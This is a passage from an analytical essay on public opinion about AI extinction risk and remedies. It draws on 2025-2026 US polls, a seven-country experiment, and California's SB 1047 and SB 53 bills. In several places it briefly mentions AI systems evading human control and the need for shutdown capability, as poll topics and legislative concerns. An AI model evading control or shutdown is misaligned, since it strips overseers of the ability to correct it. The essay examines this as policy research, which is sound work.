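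The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to about two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people who changed their estimates raised them, and newcomers to the subject were the most likely to do so. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

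Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions again right after a speaker had argued for one side. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and agreement was already so high that it could hardly rise.

The surveys in the table sampled different groups. The YouGov sample was meant to represent American voters, the undergraduates came from one university, and the event attracted people who were already interested. The surveys were also up to three years apart, while AI was advancing quickly. Any of these differences could explain a large part of the gaps, so the table doesn't establish that Harvard students worry less than other Americans or that concern has grown since 2023.

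The event does show that people can agree with the sentence and still disagree about how great the danger is. Before the talk, 57% of the audience put the chance of disaster at 40% or more, but 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. At least a third of the audience must therefore have agreed with the sentence while putting the chance below 40%.

### What the signatories gained and gave up

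Leaving out a remedy helped the May statement win the signatures of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and probably Hinton's. Who signed mattered more than how many did, because these signatures made it hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as the view of people who did not understand the technology. But without a remedy, the signatories had no way to hold one another to account. By September 2023 it was clear that the laboratories had not made the pause the other letter asked for, but nobody could have said whether a laboratory had broken the May statement.

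Other things besides the remedy changed between March and May. The March signatories accused laboratories of being in an "out-of-control race" and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI development. Altman or Hassabis could hardly have signed that comfortably, whatever the remedy. The organisers also changed, and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, did not have the Future of Life Institute's well-known connection to Musk. By May, Hinton had also left Google and begun speaking publicly about the danger.

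The October statement is a reason to doubt that proposing a remedy always narrows support. Its organisers demanded a prohibition and still attracted conservatives, religious leaders and retired military officers. Ordinary Americans may not be put off by a remedy either, since 64% of respondents to the institute's own poll thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. A prohibition would fall heavily on the laboratories, and their heads did not sign. All three backed a slowdown in 2026, however, so their absence from the March letter should not be read as a permanent objection to slowing down.

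Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the pause letter but signed the other two, believes the pause letter weakened the May statement. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. If he is right, attaching an unpopular remedy to a danger can damage later warnings that include no remedy. This would be a form of solution aversion that outlasts the original proposal, but so far it is only one campaigner's impression.

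## What the public believes about AI risk and which remedies it supports

If solution aversion strongly shaped opinion on AI, people who dislike government regulation would doubt AI's dangers. In the United States, many of those people would be Republicans. In 2026 polls, Republicans were somewhat less worried about AI than Democrats were, but they wanted the government to regulate it almost as much.

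### How worried Americans are

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% among Republicans.

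That gap is hard to interpret because people's answers about pace depend on both how dangerous they think AI is and whether they want to slow it down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but fears that China would overtake a slower America might answer that the pace is about right. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, told them that people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy, but that the speed "doesn't really bother me".

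Answers to a broader question were similar. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, 50% were more concerned and 10% were more excited.

People have several dangers in mind when they answer such questions. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll. Jobs are a more familiar worry, and in a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that job losses were his main concern, and pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*,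 but said he didn't know where it would end. Theusch might well support "regulating AI" but mean something quite different by it than a safety researcher would.

The AP-NORC poll partly avoids this problem because it also included a separate question about loss of control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

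### Support that depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, mostly using forced-choice questions, which make people pick between two stated options. The results, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), show how much support for a remedy depends on the alternative offered.

The main questions covered three policies. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. A policy of no regulation would leave users with all the responsibility for illegal activity. A ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

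| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The ban won 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when the alternative was standards, so both its supporters and its opponents could truthfully cite a figure that helps their case. At least 29% of voters must have preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation, because the shares who made those two choices add up to 129%. These voters would accept a ban to avoid having no rules, though it isn't their first choice.

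Whether a person supports a remedy can depend on which alternatives a poll offers, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same. In the first section's example, the costly remedy costs 2, and the mild one costs 0.3 and removes half as much risk. Someone who shares Ann's expectations of how well remedies work, but puts the chance of harm at 5%, would gain 2.5 from the costly remedy, or 0.5 after its cost. The mild remedy would gain them 1.25, or 0.95 after its cost, so they would prefer the costly remedy to nothing and the mild remedy to both. A poll that offered only the costly remedy or nothing would count this person as a supporter of the costly remedy, but a poll that also offered the mild one would not.

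The data-centre questions follow the same pattern. Support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. These guardrails combined safety requirements with job protections such as worker retraining, so concern about jobs may explain some of the drop.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Support for the pause was close to the 63% who preferred the AI Policy Institute's similar ban to no regulation. The survey therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans would choose a pause over strict rules.

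In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). CBS News summarised its September 2026 poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is probably the fairest short description of public opinion, although "slow" could mean anything from a few weeks of extra testing to a legal limit on training.

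The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it campaigns on AI policy and chose the wording. The option for mandatory standards named two frightening outcomes the standards would prevent but mentioned no downside for voters, such as a delayed medicine or a more expensive product. Another item combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. 84% agreed, but a voter who accepted only one of the claims had no good way to answer.

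The institute also recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys. Its margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for differences between these volunteers and other voters. The results by age give some reason to worry about such differences. Concern rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, while AP-NORC, which draws its panel at random, found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The two asked different questions, which may explain the conflicting results. The institute's figures for small groups still deserve caution, though a result as lopsided as 78 to 8 could hold even if the sample were considerably biased.

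### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, also online and without random selection. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. A majority of each party wanted strict regulation.

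International cooperation divides the parties much more. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file, whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Overall, 51% preferred coordination and 49% preferred independence, with the two parties on opposite sides.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
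|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| Regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
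| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |

The parties differ by 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast, but by only 5 on whether to regulate it strictly. Solution aversion therefore can't explain most of the gap in worry. If Republicans were less worried because they dislike regulation, they should be much less willing than Democrats to regulate, but they are only slightly less willing. Most of the gap may instead come from the greater importance Republicans attach to economic growth and to competing with China.

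AP-NORC also found that similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm, which Democrats were more likely to consider important, and on foreign competition. Both issues already divided the parties before AI became a political subject.

A remedy's framing also seems to affect partisan support, though only modestly. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support testing the most capable models for national security (65% to 56%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67% to 61%). Majorities in both parties supported all three measures, each of which would put obligations on AI companies or involve the government in checking their models.

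Few voters support preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI Policy Institute found that 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes its own law.

### Doubts about who would carry out the remedy

Americans who want the government to regulate AI do not necessarily expect it to do the job well. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think government policy probably or certainly will not ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats (80%) and independents (76%) were the most likely to hold this view. Republicans divided almost evenly, with 52% expecting government policy to succeed and 47% expecting it to fail. Some of their optimism was probably due to their party holding the White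 House.

This resembles the response scepticism that Capstick and Pidgeon described, but the CBS question was about what the government will do. A voter may be confident both that mandatory testing would work and that Congress will never require it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted protection for children and privacy, but told Ortutay and Sanders that politicians in Washington were "all just sitting there".

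Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Only 13% thought it was doing enough.

People are no more inclined to leave the matter to companies. In the May CBS poll, 78% believed AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share believed the companies wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies had good motives, including 71% who thought they wanted to advance science and medicine. Most people in both parties thought the companies were seeking power (83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans). Only 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

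This distrust of AI companies both helps and hinders campaigners. It gives people a reason to want binding rules, and the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But it also makes people wary of any remedy that companies propose, even a strict one. When the head of an AI laboratory calls for regulation, a voter who thinks the company wants power may see the proposal as an attempt to gain it.

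Balara found little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth.

### An experiment in seven countries

Polls usually ask about one proposal at a time, and people may agree with whatever sounds sensible. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people weigh desirable features against each other. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out which features affect the choice. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

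Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short introduction to each subject described benefits and risks at similar length. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against harm from AI, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

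People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular features received ratings above the midpoint of the scale on average, so people generally found regulation acceptable when it didn't take the form they preferred.

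The 12-point difference understates how strongly people preferred safety when it competed directly with innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the other 57% of pairs produced the whole difference, the safety proposal won about 60% of them. That is a clear majority, but well below the 8 in 10 who told Fox News that they wanted a careful approach. Many people will choose innovation when the question is worded evenly and offers a constructive alternative.

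The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two, which fits the even split in the Fox News poll. An international agreement on AI would therefore meet with the least public enthusiasm in the two countries that lead the technology.

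Lundgren and Tallberg also placed people on a left-right scale using three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. They had predicted that people on the left would favour government authority more than people on the right, but found no such difference. Ideology also made no difference to how strongly people preferred safety or to whether they agreed that AI requires regulation.

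People who considered AI more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Those who saw AI as a high risk were also more likely to agree that it requires regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared elites, defined as people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with the rest of the sample. Elites had a somewhat weaker preference for safety over innovation and a somewhat stronger preference for governments over technology firms. The comparison was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to a prediction beforehand. If the difference holds up, the officials and executives who decide on AI rules, most of whom belong to the elite group, may put less weight on safety than the people they are deciding for.

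### What this says about solution aversion

The results on ideology are the best evidence so far that solution aversion does not strongly affect opinion on AI, because people on the right did not have a weaker preference for safety. If they had played down the risk of AI because they disliked government intervention, they should have preferred safety less, since lower perceived risk goes with a weaker preference for safety.

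The comparison could still have missed a small effect. It pools seven countries, so an American pattern might disappear in an average that includes China and India, where left and right mean different things. Lundgren and Tallberg also mentioned no costs and included no proposal to leave AI unregulated, so even people firmly opposed to regulation had to choose between two kinds of it.

A more basic limit is that the study could not test for solution aversion, in which a proposed policy affects how much risk people perceive. Participants rated the risk of AI before they saw any proposals, so the proposals could not have influenced the ratings. That order suits testing whether perceived risk affects policy preferences, but testing for solution aversion requires showing people the policy first, as Campbell and Kay did.

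Solution aversion might also be missing from these surveys because people show it only when they dislike the solution. Most Republicans say they want mandatory standards for AI, whereas many dislike carbon taxes, so proposing standards gives them little reason to doubt the danger. The same people could respond differently to a treaty with China or a legal limit on the size of training runs. The polls are encouraging for anyone proposing testing and standards, but they don't show that people would keep believing in the danger if they disliked the proposed remedy.

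### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these surveys varied the remedy and then measured how dangerous people thought AI was. An experiment that did so would need a remedy that each side dislikes, and the Fox News poll suggests one. All participants could read the same article about evidence that AI systems may escape human control. For some, the article would end by proposing that the United States limit the most powerful systems jointly with other countries. For others, it would end by proposing that the United States impose the same limits alone. A control group would read no proposal.

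All participants would then estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI and say how convincing they found the evidence. If solution aversion affects their answers, Republicans should give lower estimates after reading about joint limits than after reading about unilateral ones, and Democrats should do the opposite. Comparing these estimates with the control group's would show whether a disliked remedy lowers belief in the risk or a preferred one raises it.

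If the effect is about 4 points, as the bigger climate studies suggest, the study would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to detect it reliably. Three versions of the article and two parties make six groups, or about 14,400 people, slightly more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in all seven countries combined. Asking people for their estimates both before and after they read the article would reduce the number needed, but might also encourage them to stick to their first answer.

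The researchers could also investigate why any effect occurred by varying who makes the proposal. For example, they could tell some participants that Republican senators support joint limits.

A second experiment, modelled on Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' videos, would test whether to explain the danger or the remedy first. Researchers could tell some people what experts think of the danger, and tell others how a law on testing would work, what it would cost and who would enforce it. They would then measure support for that law in both groups.

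The climate results suggest that explaining the law would raise support more than describing the danger would. But people know much less about AI than about climate change, so describing the danger from AI could change more minds. Existing research on arguments about AI risk is little help in choosing between them, because Field's study tested short warnings on experts and the Harvard book talk had no comparison group.

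A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs respondents on AI's positive results and on dangers such as people using it to take down energy grids. Briefings like this should lead to better-informed answers, but researchers can measure how the information changed those answers only if some respondents, chosen at random, answer without it.

### How firm these opinions are

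People can hold an opinion about AI regulation without knowing much about AI. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Few of these respondents can have a settled view on licensing or pre-release tests.

Public opinion on AI oversight varies with the wording of the question. Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, the AI Policy Institute found support ranging from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Some of this variation is reasonable, since the questions described different policies. Even the lowest figure is a majority, with 23% opposed.

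A campaign against a particular law would test public support more than a change in a poll's wording. The AI Policy Institute found that 71% of voters support mandatory safety testing before release. If support fell by 20 points, about the size of the gap in Washington State during its carbon-tax campaign, 51% would still be in favor. AI companies have a lot of money to spend on such a campaign, and voters have so far heard little about what testing would cost them.

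Overall poll results have been stable even though the public knows little about AI. Pew's and Quinnipiac's figures changed by only a few points over a year in which AI advanced a great deal. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than those who did not, so learning more about AI does not necessarily reduce support.

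A different objection is that voters may agree with all of this but care more about other things. The AP-NORC poll can't rule this out because respondents rated the importance of each goal separately, and most called each of human control, jobs, the environment and the economy very important. A politician deciding whether to fight for an AI law would want to know whether people would change their vote over it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a prediction about politics in general, not about how they themselves would vote.

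People may care more about AI when it affects their area or their work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and found that 49% opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Among employed people, 41% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI (50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans). Voters with these worries could help to pass a law on AI, but they might not care whether it covered loss of control.

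The public may also divide once the parties take clear sides, and on one question Democrats and Republicans have already switched positions. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence hardly moved, so the change is visible only when the results are broken down by party.

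The presidency changed parties between those two surveys. Some people may have followed their party's leaders, and others may have reasonably judged that AI would serve the public better or worse under a different government. Millions of people changed their view of AI in less than two years, in the direction their politics would have predicted. Yet majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, so people who become more or less confident in AI don't necessarily change which policies they support.

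In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped. Voters with so little attachment to a party line on AI can judge proposals for themselves, but they may also quickly adopt their party's position once it takes one.

A slowdown is probably the remedy most likely to divide Republicans and Democrats. Republicans are already less inclined to think AI is moving too fast, they care more about competing with China, and President Trump has opposed slowing down because of that competition. If Republican voters turn against a slowdown, they may still believe that AI is dangerous, or they may begin to doubt the danger as well. Only the second would be solution aversion. Pollsters can tell the two apart if they start asking separate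 questions about the danger and the slowdown now, before opinions become fixed.

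## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: one concern, two remedies

In 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on the dangers of frontier AI, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

Wiener's concern barely changed between the two bills. He wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Both bills deal with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human supervision. SB 53 also mentions models that evade their developer's control.

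### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to very few models. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have been covered only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million.

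Under SB 1047, developers would have had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it. They would also have had to write a safety and security protocol before training, explaining how they would test for critical harms and when they would shut the model down. The bill also required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" by stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control.

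After training a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for much beyond training and testing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

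Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused injury or damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. Developers would not have been liable for every catastrophe, because a court would have considered whether they took reasonable care, partly by comparing their protocols with those of other developers.

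### What the opponents disputed

Some opponents doubted the danger. Others thought that the bill would hurt start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and modify, or that a state should not regulate frontier AI. Many made more than one of these arguments.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, came closest to rejecting the concern behind the bill. In a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination. She also argued that the tests the bill relied on did not exist yet. She allowed that the risks of open models might justify precautions like the bill's, but said current evidence suggested otherwise, so new evidence could presumably have changed her mind.

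Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected mainly to SB 1047's remedy. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models and should not be liable for such misuse. She expected the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", to devastate open models, because programmers would not build on a model that its developer could turn off. Students and researchers would suffer too, she argued, because universities depend on open models. Li did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but she complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

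Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their control. The final text supports him, because a copy that someone else has downloaded and runs is not under the developer's control. Li's point about liability is harder to dismiss, because a company cannot recall an open model after releasing it, yet the bill would still have required the company to take care that modified copies did not cause critical harms. Bengio accepted that this would be demanding for very advanced open models, and thought it should be. He and Li therefore disagreed about how much openness to give up for safety, not only about what the bill required.

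Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them. According to ThePrint, Meta warned Wiener that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, and Google also expressed concerns.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, opposed the bill on many grounds. It said that the thresholds would soon catch start-ups, that bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already illegal, and that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. As evidence that start-ups were at risk, the firm counted three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 calculations. The count was irrelevant because that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that already met the bill's higher threshold. The firm's objection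 that executives would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury was stronger, and the legislature dropped the perjury provision that month.

OpenAI (2024) mainly disputed the state's authority. The company supported developing frontier AI safely, but argued that chemical and biological weapons were a national security matter that only the federal government had the expertise to handle. It also warned that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That fairly describes OpenAI's letter, but the company did not need to criticise individual provisions to argue that the federal government should act instead.

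Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in July that catastrophic risks were serious and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them, but it declined to support SB 1047 without amendments. It objected mainly that the state could punish a company for an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong, although nobody yet knew which precautions worked.

Anthropic proposed a different remedy, under which companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but could decide what to put in it. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic thought this would appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore dangers they did not believe in and take the consequences if they were wrong.

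A liability rule is a clever way around a disagreement over p, the chance of harm. Someone who puts the chance as low as Cat does in the first section's example, or lower, expects to pay almost nothing under the rule and so has little reason to fight it. Four of the bill's supporters argued similarly that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company can pay no more than it owns, which could be far less than the damage from a catastrophe, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has less reason to prevent the worst cases.

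Those four supporters were Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum", since companies would need no licence or permission to train a model and would assess its risks themselves. They would have preferred federal rules too, but thought Congress was gridlocked. Hinton had dismissed a pause the year before because China would not stop, but that objection did not apply to SB 1047 because the bill did not require anyone to stop.

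By late August, the legislature had accepted many of Anthropic's amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that one of the worst outcomes would be for people to associate preventing catastrophic risks with burdensome or illogical rules. He was in effect predicting solution aversion. He also blamed much of the opposition on supporters who had noticed the problem too late.

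| | The danger | The remedy | The state's right to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Too little evidence of catastrophic harm | Tests not ready; bad for open models | No objection |
| Li | Wanted attention to bias and deepfakes | Bad for open models and universities | No objection |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Existing laws already cover it | Bad for start-ups and open models | Unconstitutional |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Could drive engineers out of California | A federal matter |
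| Anthropic, July 2024 | Accepted | Too much enforcement before any harm | No objection |

All five objected to the remedy, but only Lofgren clearly disputed the evidence of danger. If the others meant what they wrote, more evidence would have persuaded few of them. Some may not have meant it, since a company can easily say that it shares a bill's aims, and saying so makes its opposition look more reasonable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake, as did Li, who ran an AI start-up. On the other side, Wiener's office had helped get Bengio's article published.

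### A veto that accepted the danger

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener about both the danger and the state's authority. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, and said he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it.

Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

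He proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new safeguards (Fortune, 2024). Li later co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the group used empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. It found growing evidence for severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

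The group's approach was to "trust, but verify". It recommended that companies disclose how they manage the risks of their models and that third parties assess those risks. It also supported incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 began as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In July 2025, Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand it into a transparency bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

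Under SB 53, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must now publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws and policies.

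| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 calculations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides what precautions to take |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | No requirement |
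| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

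Legislators also dropped the requirement that cloud computing companies identify customers who could train a large model, and the Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen changes to the thresholds. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that can incur it. A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one.

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when it passed. The Assembly committee's version would have required annual audits from 2030 and protected every employee who reported a catastrophic risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press report, attributed the weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

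*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. Employees outside that definition still have a general right under California law to report violations. But SB 53 allows a company to release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own framework, so an engineer outside the safety team could see a serious danger and have no violation to report.

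### Why more people accepted SB 53

Newsom's change of sides mattered most, because both bills had already passed the legislature when they reached him. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 after giving the amended SB 1047 only lukewarm approval. Li had opposed SB 1047 but helped write the report on which Wiener based SB 53. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, sponsored both bills.

OpenAI's position hardly changed. In August 2025, it urged Newsom to align state rules with national standards and warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic also preferred federal rules but was unwilling to wait for them. The two companies took similar public positions on the danger in both years but continued to disagree about whether California should act. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in July.

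Wiener may have won agreement by changing the remedy while everyone kept their views on the risk. This fits what Newsom and Anthropic wrote, since both accepted the danger in 2024. It also fits the design of SB 53, which protects start-ups with a revenue threshold and drops the kill switch that worried developers of open models. Companies can also satisfy its incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent, a small step towards what OpenAI wanted.

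SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objection. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as SB 1047 and gives no more weight to whether a model is used for something risky. A small, specialised model that could help someone make a weapon would fall outside both bills. The working group may have persuaded Newsom that a threshold based on size is reasonable. It seems at least as likely that he minded the threshold less once crossing it had milder consequences.

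The other explanation is that people agreed to SB 53 because it requires much less. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic's change of position fits this explanation well. SB 53 includes most of what the company asked for in July 2024: a published plan with no prescribed content, no new agency, no checks on cloud customers, narrower whistleblower protection and 15 days to report an incident. It leaves out liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval, but it then endorsed SB 53, which relies mostly on transparency, with modest fines.

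The votes on SB 53 also suggest this. The Senate passed the original version by 37 votes to 0. After Wiener added the duties on AI companies, the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

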